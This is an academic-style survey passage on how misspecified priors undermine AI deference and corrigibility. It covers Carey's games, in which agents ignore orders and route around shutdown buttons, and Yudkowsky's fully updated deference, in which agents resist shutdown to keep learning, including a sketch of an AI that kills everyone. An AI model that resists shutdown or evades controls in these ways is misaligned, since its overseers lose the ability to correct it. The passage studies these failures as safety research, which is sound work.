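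One of their applications shows that a false assumption can be harmless. Suppose a statistician fits a flexible curve to noisy data and wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed. Under suitable conditions, belief still concentrates on the true curve, because the error affects only the description of the noise. An omission from a robot's model could be similarly harmless if it has no bearing on the decisions the robot has to make.

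Belief may not concentrate on the best fit, P*, even if the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it, where "neighbourhood" means hypotheses with nearly the same divergence. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) give two counterexamples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*. In the first, the prior meets this condition but P* is outside its support as measured by an ordinary distance between distributions. In the second, P* is inside the support by both standards, and belief still fails to concentrate on it. They then prove concentration under extra assumptions. The simplest case is a model that is both convex and compact, meaning roughly that a few small regions can cover it. For models that are neither, they require the likelihood ratios to vary continuously and limit either the size of the model or how the prior spreads over it. These problems do not affect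 a two-item list, but they matter for a designer who hopes to avoid misspecification by giving the robot a very rich set of hypotheses.

### Confidence without a better fit

In the first example, A at least predicts better than B, but Grünwald and van Ommen describe a model in which the agent becomes very confident even though neither hypothesis is better. The probability of a yes is 0.2 under one hypothesis and 0.8 under the other, and the true rate is 0.5. Each yes multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.2 by four, and each no divides them by four. If the prior odds are even, the odds after n₁ yeses and n₀ noes are 4^(n₁ − n₀), so they depend only on the difference between the two counts.

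Suppose that 55 of 100 answers are yes. The surplus is ten, and the odds are 2²⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of 0.8. Odds at least this steep, in one direction or the other, occur in about 37% of runs. More data tend to make the odds steeper, because the typical surplus grows with the square root of the number of answers. After 10,000 answers it is about 100, which gives odds of 2²⁰⁰. The odds are no steeper than 16 to 1 either way in about 24% of runs after 100 answers, but in only 2.4% after 10,000.

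Chance determines which hypothesis is ahead, and the lead keeps changing. Esponda and Pouzo show this with rates of 0.25 and 0.75, an example they trace to Berk. The log odds follow a random walk with no drift, which almost surely reaches arbitrarily large values in both directions and crosses zero infinitely often. The agent is almost certain of one hypothesis for a long time, then almost certain of the other, and keeps alternating forever. This happens under any prior that gives both hypotheses some probability.

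The problem arises because the model is not convex, meaning that it does not include every average of its own hypotheses. The equal average of 0.2 and 0.8 is 0.5, the true rate, but no hypothesis on the list predicts 0.5 for every answer. The agent predicts 0.5 only when it gives the two hypotheses even odds, and the next answer shifts those odds. If the model included every rate from 0.2 to 0.8, belief would settle on 0.5. In the tidying example, adding every rate between 30% and 80% would include the true rate of 60%. That would fix the robot's predictions, but it would not explain why the owner says yes 60% of the time, so C would still be missing from the list.

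A convex model includes the average of any two of its hypotheses. Two hypotheses that make different predictions cannot tie for best fit in such a model, even if the truth lies outside it, because if they fit equally well, their average fits better than either. Grünwald and van Ommen add that, in general, belief concentrates as fast as it would under a correct model only if the model is convex. A list of objectives is seldom convex. In the kitchen example, averaging the behaviour expected for soup and for a sandwich gives a mixture of ingredients that neither objective predicts.

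The lack of convexity can do more damage in larger models. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated data in which the quantity to predict was zero on average whatever the inputs. About half the data points were noisy, and the rest were exactly zero. The Bayesian learner assumed that the noise was the same everywhere and considered models with many input variables as well as the correct one, which uses none. As the data accumulated, it put most of its probability on increasingly complicated models. In a related experiment, where the best model uses four input variables, the learner's average squared error over roughly the first 100 observations was about three times that of the best hypothesis. If the number of variables is limited, the learner eventually recovers, but in one set of experiments it needed vastly more data than it would have under a correct model.

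Bayes' rule favoured the complicated models because their hypotheses, though poor individually, predicted well when averaged. A Bayesian agent predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and here that average predicted the noiseless points much better than the best single hypothesis did. Making the model convex would prevent this, but for ordinary regression the designer would have to allow the noise to be any mixture of bell curves, which is impractical. Grünwald and van Ommen instead make the learner update more slowly.

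### When the agent's actions determine its evidence

So far, the agent's actions have not affected the evidence it receives. But a robot that acts on its beliefs influences what it sees next, so the best-fitting hypothesis can depend on its behaviour. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, described the states in which such an agent can settle. An action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it is optimal under some belief that includes only hypotheses that best fit the data the action produces. The definition also covers mixtures, in which the agent takes several actions in fixed proportions.

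Their 2026 survey illustrates the idea with an overconfident worker, whose average output is (ability + effort) × return. The worker is wrongly certain of their own ability and tries to learn the return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their ability is 1 but they believe it is 2, the true return is 2, and effort costs half its square, so the best effort equals the return. A worker who starts with effort 2 produces 6 on average. Believing their ability is 2, they infer a return of 6/4 = 1.5 and cut effort to 1.5. Average output falls to 5, so they infer a return of about 1.43 and cut effort again. Effort and believed return both settle at √2, or about 1.41, with average output at 4.83. There the false model predicts average output exactly, so more data of the same kind will never correct it.

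Other agents never settle. Esponda and Pouzo's survey describes a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and who would sell 34 units at the lower price and 2 at the higher, for revenues of 68 and 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but considers only lines that are too low and too flat to fit both figures. Sales at a price of 2 favour a line that predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist raises the price. Sales at the higher price then favour lines that predict a revenue of between 54 and 60 at the lower one, so the monopolist cuts the price again. The only equilibrium is a mixture of the two prices in which the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies how such agents behave in the long run, including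 cases in which their actions never converge.

Ties can also keep an agent switching between actions. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) describes a seller who can charge any whole number from 3 to 7. Customers' valuations are spread evenly from 3 to 7, but the seller believes the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts 37.5% and the high range 62.5%. Both are equally wrong, so the odds wander as they do in the coin example. The seller charges 5 while it thinks the high range is more likely. Eventually a run of refusals makes the low range look almost certain, and the seller cuts the price to 4. At that price 75% of customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so the seller returns to 5. It earns an average of 2.5 per customer at 5, but would earn 3 if it stayed at 4.

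The price of 5 is a Berk–Nash equilibrium because it is optimal under one of the two tied hypotheses. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that for an agent to settle on an action, the action must remain optimal whichever of the tied hypotheses the agent favours, because chance will eventually make each of them look almost certain. This holds for patient agents, who value what they could learn from experimenting, as well as for short-sighted ones. Fudenberg and colleagues also showed that if an action is strictly better than every alternative under every belief over its best-fitting hypotheses, an agent whose initial beliefs are close enough to those hypotheses will very probably end up taking it forever. Only such actions have this property.

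An agent can get stuck on the worse action. In another of their examples, a seller chooses low or high output, and a rival who has seen the choice responds. The rival produces a high quantity with probability 2/3 after low output and 1/3 after high output, but the seller believes that its own choice has no effect on the rival's. Low output earns 1.83 on average and high output 2.33. A seller who produces little usually faces a rival who produces a lot, and expects the rival to do the same if it switches. It therefore expects only 1.67 from high output and stays with low. A seller who starts with high output has equally good reason to stay there. Under any prior with the same support, the seller can settle on either output with positive probability, so early chance events can decide which.

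Lock-in can also happen when the prior includes the relevant truth but the agent's actions produce no evidence about it. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a central bank that is unsure whether fixing its exchange rate would provoke a speculative attack. It considers two possible probabilities, 10% and 90%, and the correct one is 10%. If the bank starts out sufficiently convinced of the higher figure, it lets its currency float. Nobody attacks a floating currency in this model, so the bank never learns that it was wrong. A robot that stops asking its owner questions could be in a similar position.

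When two explanations fit the data equally well, Berk's theorem does not determine which one the agent will believe. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) answers this for models with a continuous range of parameters and a smooth prior that is positive everywhere. In one example, a worker's career is not advancing. The worker may have no ability, in which case circumstances make no difference, or may have some ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, but belief concentrates on the first.

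The first explanation is favoured because it requires only ability to be close to a particular value, while the second requires this of both ability and circumstances. After n observations, a parameter fits almost perfectly if it is within about 1/√n of the value it needs. The prior probability close to the required values therefore shrinks like 1/√n for the first explanation and like 1/n for the second. The odds in favour of the first grow in proportion to √n, so a hundred times as much data multiplies them by only ten, whereas a difference in fit would make them grow exponentially.

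Jin shows that an agent that also chooses actions can settle only on an action that is optimal under the explanations this process selects. Sometimes no such action exists, and the agent cycles. Lasting cycles can occur even if the prior's support includes the true parameter, but only for a set of true parameters to which the prior gives probability zero. Both sellers who cycle above do so because their models exclude the truth.

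## How a mistaken prior removes the reason to defer

A reward-uncertain agent asks before it acts because it thinks the action might do harm. If its prior excludes the true objective, it can lose that reason in two ways. Evidence can concentrate its belief on a hypothesis that favours the action, so that it gradually stops asking. Or every hypothesis in the prior's support can favour the action from the start, so the agent has no reason to ask, however uncertain it is about everything else.

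### Learning its way out of asking

The robot in the earlier example offers to tidy its owner's room. Hypothesis A predicts that the owner will say yes 80% of the time, and hypothesis B predicts 30%. Under the owner's real objective, C, the owner says yes 60% of the time. The robot could also throw out a pile of old papers, which would be worth +10 to the owner under A and −10 under B. It could ask first, but it expects the owner to answer wrongly 2% of the time.

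Let q be the robot's probability for B. The veto of an owner who never erred would save 10q on average, but mistaken answers cost 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 whichever hypothesis is true. As long as the robot leans towards A, its incentive to defer is therefore

Δ = 10q − 0.2

The robot therefore asks only while q is above 2%. The possible gain and loss are the same size here, so it asks only while it thinks harm is more likely than a mistake by the owner.

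A probability of 2% for B means odds of 49 to 1 in favour of A, or log odds of 3.89. The log odds rise by about 0.087 per answer, so the robot typically stops asking after about 45 answers on tidying, but chance can make it stop much sooner. If the first four answers are all yes, which happens in 13% of runs, the odds pass 49 to 1, although a single no would then bring them back to about 14 to 1 and the robot would ask again.

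The robot would stop asking after about 25 answers if it put the owner's error rate at 10%, and after about 79 if it put the rate at 0.1%, so a hundredfold drop in the assumed error rate only roughly triples the number of answers. The robot may also overestimate the error rate. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that a person who has to choose between options they find incomparable will look irrational to the robot, because they may choose differently on different days.

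Now suppose that under C the papers matter to the owner, so that throwing them out is worth −10. After 100 answers, the odds for A are typically about 6,200 to 1. The robot doesn't ask because it expects asking to lose about 0.2 through occasional mistaken refusals. Asking would have reduced the owner's expected loss from 10 to 0.2.

The owner may notice in time and tell the robot to stop. A refusal has probability 0.02 under A and 0.98 under B, so it reduces the odds in favor of A by a factor of 49, to about 127 to 1. If the robot is free to choose, it expects about +9.8 from carrying on, and it attributes the refusal to human error. It cannot consider the correct explanation, that the owner wants something else and is refusing for good reason. Adam Gleave gives an everyday example in a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022), which he wrote with Rachel Freedman. An AI system convinced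 that someone loves vanilla ice cream may interpret "please no give me chocolate" as a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

Repeating the refusal can help. A second refusal would reduce the odds to about 2.6 to 1, and the robot would start asking again. A third would make B more probable than A. But this treats each refusal as independent evidence. If the robot thinks the owner has misunderstood what is in the pile, hearing "no" again adds little. Every further 45 answers about tidying also typically make the robot confident enough in A to outweigh one more refusal. After 200 answers, it would take five refusals to make B more probable.

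A designer could make the robot certain that its owner never errs. A single refusal would then rule out A, whatever the odds. Neth doubts that this is workable, because many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate model of human psychology, and people do send misleading signals. An agent that could not allow for misleading signals would do badly at such tasks, so developers would probably not deploy it in critical roles.

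The robot stopped asking because its prior left C out altogether. If it had given C a prior probability of only 1% and split the rest evenly between A and B, then in a run where 60% of the answers were yes, the combined probability of B and C would never have fallen below about 25%, and the robot would have kept asking.

### When every hypothesis agrees

An agent whose belief is concentrated on one hypothesis still gives the rival some probability, so enough contrary evidence can make the rival probable. But no evidence can reverse a ranking that holds under every hypothesis in the support. Suppose that R(x; θ) is greater than R(y; θ) for every θ the agent considers possible. An average of positive differences is positive, so the agent expects more from x than from y under its prior and under every posterior it could reach. Evidence can change only the size of the expected difference.

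Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of misspecification on the off-switch game to future work. Carey studied them in a series of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017, revised 2018). At each step, a person gives an order, and the agent hears it before choosing its own action. The agent can take an action whose true reward is 2 − 52θ or an alternative whose reward is 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the agent believes that the first action's reward is 2 + 52θ.

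| | True reward of the action | Reward according to the faulty agent | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| θ = 1 | −50 | 54 | 1 |

An agent without the error relies on the person's orders. Before it receives one, it values the action at −24 on average, but an order to take the action convinces it that θ is almost certainly 0, and it obeys. The faulty agent is just as unsure about θ but prefers the action whichever value θ has. It believes the person errs less than 1% of the time, and it interprets an order to take the alternative as such an error for either value of θ. It therefore learns nothing about θ from the order and ignores it.

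In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the loss of 50 in those cases contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever orders the person gives. If the person always gives the best order, it is −1.05. An off switch that the person can ask the agent to use before the damage is done doesn't change what the faulty agent does, because switching off is worth 0 and the agent believes that carrying on is worth 2 or 54.

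How badly the person fares in the game depends on the numbers Carey chose. With the same rewards, a person who gives the best orders would break even if about 5.9% of agents were faulty, and come out ahead if fewer were. But a faulty agent is indifferent to orders no matter how rare such agents are.

Carey notes that, with trivial changes to the game, a mistaken prior causes the same problem as the sign error. Suppose the agent has the right formula but its prior includes only θ = 0. It then values the action at 2 and the alternative at 1, so no order can change its choice. If θ is really 1, the person loses 50.

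Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, prove a related result for robots that estimate θ and then take the best action under that estimate. Such a robot carries out an order only if the order is optimal under some θ it considers. In their example, θ assigns a weight to each of two features, and the three available actions score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on those features. If the weights add up to more than zero, the third action is best, and if they add up to less than zero, the first is. The middle action is never strictly best. If the middle action is standing still, the robot will not obey an order to stand still, even though the first action is best under some of its hypotheses and the third is best under others.

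That result needs care when applied to a Bayesian agent with a short list of objectives. The agent may choose a compromise that none of its hypotheses ranks first, because the compromise does tolerably well under all of them. But it will never choose an option that every hypothesis ranks below the same alternative.

### Why the earlier guarantees do not apply

The off-switch theorem guarantees a positive incentive to wait only for a robot that thinks the action might be harmful and trusts the person completely. Carey's faulty agent meets neither condition, because it is certain that the action is better than the alternative and it allows for human mistakes.

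Milli and colleagues prove that, even when the person can make mistakes, a robot that acts on its average estimate of θ never does worse in expectation than one that follows every order. Carey points out that this assumes the robot's posterior is correct. If it is, the person's average gain from the robot's disobedience equals the gain the robot expects. The faulty agent expects to gain 27 by taking the action against orders, but the person, who gave the order because θ is 1, loses 51. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, writing that a robot's advantage from autonomy can easily turn into "the rebellion regret".

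Gleave cautions against giving this criticism too much weight, because any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. As far as Gleave knows, the researchers who proposed CIRL never believed that it would keep an agent open to correction under Carey's assumptions. This is fair to the researchers, but it does not settle whether a designer can rely on an agent's uncertainty to make it accept shutdown. Carey argues that a shutdown button is meant to stop the system when every other assurance has failed. If the button works only when the prior and reward function are free of critical errors, it is least reliable in those cases.

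Carey also argues that designers cannot realistically rule out such errors. The agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, but exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers will therefore use approximations, which would have to be free of bugs and still let the agent learn whatever turns out to be important. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the research, concludes in *New paper*, its announcement of Carey's results, that a system that learns its utility function still needs additional lines of defence.

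### A switch the agent does not control

The obvious remedy is to make the agent shut down when told to, whatever it believes. Another of Carey's games adds this requirement and leaves the agent otherwise unchanged. The person first orders the alternative. A sound agent obeys, for a payoff of 1. A faulty agent starts on the action anyway, and the person then orders it to shut down, for a payoff of 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A person who uses their knowledge of θ can raise this to 1.45 by ordering the action and letting it run whenever θ is 0.

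This works as long as the agent has to pass through a state where the person can stop it. Carey next adds a route to the same reward that avoids that state. The faulty agent takes this route, because even a person who shared its objective might press the button by mistake. The loss of 50 then recurs, and the game's value is negative again.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down is no better, because a reward of 100 makes both the faulty agent and the sound one stop, and neither does anything useful. A subtler scheme, which Stuart Armstrong calls utility indifference, gives the agent exactly the reward for shutting down that it would have expected from continuing. In Carey's simple version, the result depends on a trivial difference in reward. If avoiding the button reduces the agent's reward by 0.01, it goes past the button and lets the person stop it, so the game is again worth playing.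 If avoiding the button increases the agent's reward by 0.01, perhaps because it can use the button's parts for something else, it avoids the button and the person loses.

A designer could try to make the agent exactly indifferent between avoiding the button and being shut down, and have it defer to the person whenever two options tie. The agent would then defer whenever its actions could affect the chance of shutdown, which leaves little point in giving it autonomy. Carey does not find a satisfactory version of this design.

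Each condition that Soares and colleagues set for a corrigible agent, meaning one that accepts correction, fails in at least one of these games. Such an agent should shut down when told to, have no reason to prevent or cause the order, and build other agents only if they also obey. The last condition fails when the attempt to protect the button fails, because the agent could also avoid shutdown by building a successor without a button.

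Carey proposes a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The rest of the system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some small incentive to keep it, even if the reward function, the prior or the list of available actions is wrong. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, but doesn't construct one.

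Verifying the module establishes only what happens when a shutdown command reaches it. The rest of the system, which may still be wrong, determines whether the agent tries to avoid or disable the module. If the agent can reach its own hardware, its incentives therefore matter as much as the module's code. A module would still be better than relying on the whole prior, especially for an agent that cannot reach its hardware.

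### Deference that does not depend on the prior

Another approach is to give the agent a reason to obey that doesn't depend on what it might learn. Thorstad argues that agents who care about human preferences will probably also care about having defied an order, even apart from the order's consequences. In the tidying example, an agent that has heard one refusal expects about 9.8 from carrying on, so it would stop if it counted disobedience as a loss of 10. Carey's faulty agent would need a loss of more than 27. If every hypothesis in the prior includes a large enough loss, the agent will keep deferring, because no evidence about the owner's other wishes can outweigh that loss. The designer has to make the loss large enough and define disobedience correctly.

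Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops a detailed version of this idea. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five separate scores. In order of weight, from α₁ to α₅, they reward waiting for a person's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Waiting scores +1, while acting without approval or switching itself off scores −1. Bypassing the person therefore costs the agent 2α₁. The truthfulness score can change by at most 2 and the score for avoiding irreversible effects by at most 1. If the task reward always lies between −B and B, the agent will wait as long as

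2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

This condition does not include the agent's beliefs about the task. A sign error like Carey's would leave the task reward within the same bounds, so it could not make bypassing worthwhile. The second score also gives the agent a reason to leave the switch alone, which Carey's module lacked. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game the agent always waits, even if the person makes mistakes or has different information from the agent.

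Always asking loses the most when the agent cannot explain what it knows. In the file-deletion example from the partially observable off-switch game, an assistant that always asks earns an average of 1, while the best strategy without communication earns 7/4. Nayebi's agent, however, can send messages. If it truthfully reports whether the code is legacy or modern, the person can make the right decision in all four cases, and the average rises to 2.

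The design narrows the problem of misspecification. In practice the agent would have to learn the five scores, and Nayebi shows that in one round the probability of acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible grows at most in proportion to the largest error in what it has learned. That maximum covers every situation that can arise, including those unlike training, so a small average error is not enough. If the agent learned the deference score with its sign reversed, it would be no easier to correct than Carey's agent. Still, it is much simpler to specify whether an agent waited for approval than to specify everything its owner wants.

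The guarantee for many rounds assumes that the safety margin for each of the first, third and fourth scores is greater than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, where γ is how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. The margin for the fourth score is at most α₄, and the weights add up to more than 4α₄ because each of the first three is larger than α₄, so the assumption can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that plans ahead to any useful extent has a much higher γ, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

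Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since a person may approve something harmful. The proof that the person benefits overall assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever the evidence suggests that its action would be worse than shutdown. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the altered version will ever misbehave, although checking its behaviour over a limited number of steps is feasible.

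Benavoli and colleagues give shutdown instructions absolute priority over the task, so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh them. This means nobody has to know how large the task reward could become. They also make the agent prefer whichever the person instructs, shutting down or staying on, so that it has no standing preference for either. They warn that this simple idea is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

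Two other designs do not rely on uncertainty about the objective. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent repeatedly chooses between acting on its own and asking for oversight, and it learns from rewards to ask when the risk is high. This could spare people unnecessary questions, but the design depends on rewards that correctly identify risky situations. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent with deliberately incomplete preferences. The agent is neutral between running for a longer or a shorter time, so it has no reason to resist being switched off early.

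All these designs lose some performance when the prior is right, because a robot with a correct model does better by disobeying some mistaken orders. The loss is smaller if the robot must obey only an order to stop, because it can still use its own judgement about everything else. How much performance a designer should give up for this protection depends on how likely the prior is to be wrong. The robot's confidence is a poor guide to that likelihood, since the tidying robot is most confident after hundreds of answers, when it is also hardest to stop.

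## The agent that expects to finish learning

The tidying robot stopped asking because of what it had come to believe. An agent can also resist being switched off because of what it expects to learn, even while it is still very unsure of its objective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this argument in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. A fully updated agent is one that has already used all the evidence about its objective that it can reasonably get.

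### Why the agent would shut down

Yudkowsky's agent assigns a probability of one third to each of three possible true objectives, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The agent also believes that if Uᵢ is the true objective, people left to themselves will pursue a goal Vᵢ whose result is fairly good under Uᵢ.

The agent starts to optimise U₁, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and infers that U₁ is wrong. It now gives U₂ and U₃ even odds. It could carry on with U₁ anyway, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, optimise the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave matters to people. Write u for the outcome that is best on the average, and v₂ and v₃ for what people would bring about in each case. The agent prefers shutting down to optimising the average if

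½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent considers two objectives equally likely, and that pursuing either one alone would score 100 under that objective and 0 under the other. Whether it picks one or splits its effort evenly, its expected score is 50. People would score 60 under whichever objective is true, so the agent prefers to shut down. People are much worse at optimising than the agent, but they know what to aim at, and this advantage grows with the number of candidate objectives. With a thousand equally likely objectives that have nothing in common, the agent would expect to score 0.1 by splitting its effort, so it would defer even to people who could score only 1.

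A good compromise between the possible objectives removes the advantage. Yudkowsky notes that if the only two possibilities are that paperclips matter and that staples matter, a universe filled half with paperclips and half with staples will probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do.

### The sixth option

The agent can also avoid being shut down, gather the remaining evidence, and then optimise whatever objective that evidence supports. If it can find out for certain whether U₂ or U₃ is right, this plan is worth 100, compared with 60 for shutting down. If it would identify the right one only with probability r, the plan is worth 100r, and the agent stays on as long as r is above 0.6.

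The comparison also depends on what people would do after the shutdown. They would probably not go on without AI, and might well restart an improved version of the same system. If the agent expected that successor to achieve 95, it would stay on only if r were above 0.95. It would then have to judge how far to trust its successor, which is also a hard problem.

In the original example, U₂ and U₃ favour completely different outcomes, but both rank staying on and learning above shutting down. Because all the agent's hypotheses give that ranking, evidence about which one is true can't change the agent's choice. The agent values information from people but not their ability to control it. Neth separated learning from deferring with an example in which the owner's answers might be wrong. Here the agent can believe everything people tell it about the objective and still refuse to shut down.

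Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a short sketch. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. Its makers urge it to shut down, arguing that they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks them for the colour, learns that it is red, kills everyone, and then makes red paperclips.

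### Acting now on a later update

An agent that expects to gather evidence about its objective can act on that expectation before the evidence arrives, because it compares whole plans using its current beliefs. It cannot predict which objective the evidence will favour, since if it could, it should already have shifted its belief towards that objective. But it can predict that, whichever objective the evidence favours, it will get more of what that objective rewards if it is in control at the time, and this is enough reason to avoid the off switch now.

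Yudkowsky adds that if people can foresee that such an agent will eventually want to run things without interference, so can an agent that predicts at least as well as they do. He writes T for the objective that a given prior leads to once the agent has observed everything it reasonably can. He concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent with that prior will be as corrigible or incorrigible as one that had T as its fixed objective from the start.

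That seems right about shutdown but too strong about everything else. An agent that does not yet know T still has good reason to ask questions and avoid anything irreversible. In the example, acting on a guess is worth 50 and learning first is worth 100, so the agent will do nothing drastic for a while. Yudkowsky thinks that if designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to the right objective, they could probably get this caution just by telling the young AI true facts, such as that the universe is fragile and that waiting another month would teach it more. He doesn't think anyone knows how to write such a prior.

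The agent has the same reason to protect its prior. If programmers try to replace the prior with one that would lead the agent to something other than T, the agent sees the change as a plan to optimise the wrong thing. By default, then, a prior over objectives is no easier to correct than a fixed objective.

### Uncertainty that no evidence can resolve

The problem arises because the agent expects to learn more, so a designer might try to make it believe that it can't. If the agent could never learn from observation whether U₂ or U₃ is right, staying on to find out would be pointless. Yudkowsky considers several versions of this fix, and each removes a condition the agent needed to defer.

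The agent was willing to shut down because it believed that people would act differently under U₂ and U₃, but in that case it can learn which is true by watching them. If it instead believes that people would do the same thing, v, in either case, their behaviour won't help it tell U₂ from U₃, but it could bring about v itself. The outcome that is best on average is by definition at least as good as v, so the inequality for shutting down can no longer hold. (Yudkowsky says only that the agent can "probably" do better than people here, since it might be unable to produce v.) And if the agent's uncertainty has nothing to do with human behaviour, a person's decision to switch it off carries no information about the objective, so the agent has no reason to defer.

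In the remaining case, people know or will later work out something that the agent can never learn by asking them, watching them or modelling how they think. This could happen with a weak agent, but it is hard to rely on it happening with a very capable one.

An agent that has stopped learning also behaves as if it were not uncertain. Suppose its probabilities for U₂ and U₃ are p₂ and p₃ and will never change. The expected value of any outcome o is then

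Ū(o) = p₂U₂(o) + p₃U₃(o)

Because p₂ and p₃ are constants, Ū is a fixed function, and the agent makes exactly the same choices as one certain that its objective is Ū. If its probabilities stay evenly split between paperclips and staples, it acts like a machine built to value each at one half. Russell (2017), in slides for a conference talk, makes the general point that uncertainty about objectives is irrelevant in standard decision problems unless the environment provides further information about those objectives, for instance through human actions.

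In an interview (Filan, 2021), Hadfield-Menell explains that Soares and colleagues had to rely on indifference to get their agent to accept oversight because it had no way of acquiring more information about its utility function. A reward-uncertain agent can acquire such information while it is learning, but once it has finished, it is in the same position as their agent.

How much the agent still expects to learn therefore matters more than how uncertain it is. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* proposes measuring expected learning by the expected KL divergence between the agent's future beliefs and its present ones. An agent with three equally likely objectives can expect to gain at most log₂3 bits (about 1.58) over its whole future, so the amount it expects to gain from each further stretch of evidence must eventually shrink.

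In practice the agent would stop learning earlier, because the information it needs takes effort to produce. Hadfield-Menell thinks that people put real effort, and sometimes psychological strain, into working out what they want and what kind of world they want to live in. The best joint strategy may then identify the person's objective only partly, and the agent would act on the average of the objectives it still considered possible.

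An agent can also wrongly believe that it has finished learning. The earlier learner considers only yes-rates of 0.2 and 0.8 when the true rate is 0.5. For long stretches it is almost certain of one rate and so expects to learn almost nothing more, but later answers repeatedly overturn its belief.

### If the true objective is on the list

Ivan Vendrov replies to Yudkowsky that the example assigns zero prior probability to people's actual objective. The hypotheses are U₁, U₂ and U₃, but people pursue some V that resembles one of them. Anyone who advocates reward uncertainty would insist on including V, so Vendrov adds it to the hypotheses and asks whether the problem remains.

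Suppose the true objective is U₂. The agent refuses to shut down, learns that U₂ is right, and achieves a utility of 100 for people who would have achieved 60 without it. If the agent's expectations were correct, the people who tried to shut it down were making a mistake, and resisting them benefited them. If its expectations were incorrect, the agent made the mistake, and more capable agents should make fewer mistakes of this kind. Vendrov concludes that the problem should shrink as capability grows.

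The first half of this reply is convincing, but the second half assumes more. The agent interprets behaviour through its model of humans. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, observes in a comment on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* that the likelihoods in such a model are not facts about the world, so nothing ensures that the agent gets them right. If the model is wrong, better reasoning will only make the agent more accurate in deriving the wrong conclusion from it. Vendrov concedes a different weakness, that developers may select systems more for acting effectively than for having true beliefs.

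Shah does not find the objection from fully updated deference very compelling either. His own objections to reward uncertainty are that it is hard to guarantee that the prior includes the truth and hard to interpret behaviour correctly. If both difficulties somehow vanished, he would be content with an agent that prevented people from shutting it down, which he calls "aligned but not corrigible". Such an agent would be like parents who care about their toddler but don't comply when it wishes them dead in a rage.

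Such an agent would also be in no hurry to finish learning. If it has a billion years to optimise the universe, a thousand years is a millionth of that time. Shah points out that it would be worth spending those thousand years to learn a single bit about the objective, provided the bit had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the result. He worries that the margin for error is narrow, because a slightly wrong model of humans might produce a slightly wrong objective that nobody could then correct. He isn't sure that this would end in catastrophe, since there is a great deal of evidence that people don't want to be killed.

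When Filan asks what happens once the robot has learned everything it can, Hadfield-Menell answers, much as Shah does, that the designers don't need an off switch if they set up the inference correctly and the uncertainty is truly gone. He adds that people's preferences may drift, in which case the robot never runs out of things to learn. Drift gives the robot a lasting reason to listen, but hardly a reason to accept being shut down, since it can listen only while it is on. Neth also worries that an agent might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Hadfield-Menell suspects it is a mistake to build systems whose behaviour approaches that of a fully rational agent in the limit.

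Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Vendrov that including the true objective in the prior assumes a solution to the problem people were hoping to avoid. Many researchers doubt that anyone can write down a learning procedure that gives the right answer even with unlimited data, and they were interested in corrigibility because it might make such a procedure unnecessary. Christiano concludes from fully updated deference that reward uncertainty cannot remove the need for one, because once all the evidence is in, the outcome depends entirely on whether the procedure was right.

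Christiano had already written about that procedure in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He likes that researchers can already start building systems that infer what a user wants. The "easy" problem in the title is the one that remains if the system has unlimited data about human behaviour and unlimited computing power. He still sees a use for reward uncertainty if that limit is far away, and thinks a system might learn the narrower task of staying correctable without that uncertainty. Vendrov accepted most of this and thought the remaining disagreement might be only about how best to teach the subject.

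### Russell's answer

According to Christiano's account of a conversation with Russell, Russell accepts that goal inference may be hard in the limit, but hopes that cognitive science can keep pace with AI, so that at each stage our best prior is good enough for us to be happy with machines that optimise it. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short transitional period, or if AI does much of the cognitive science.

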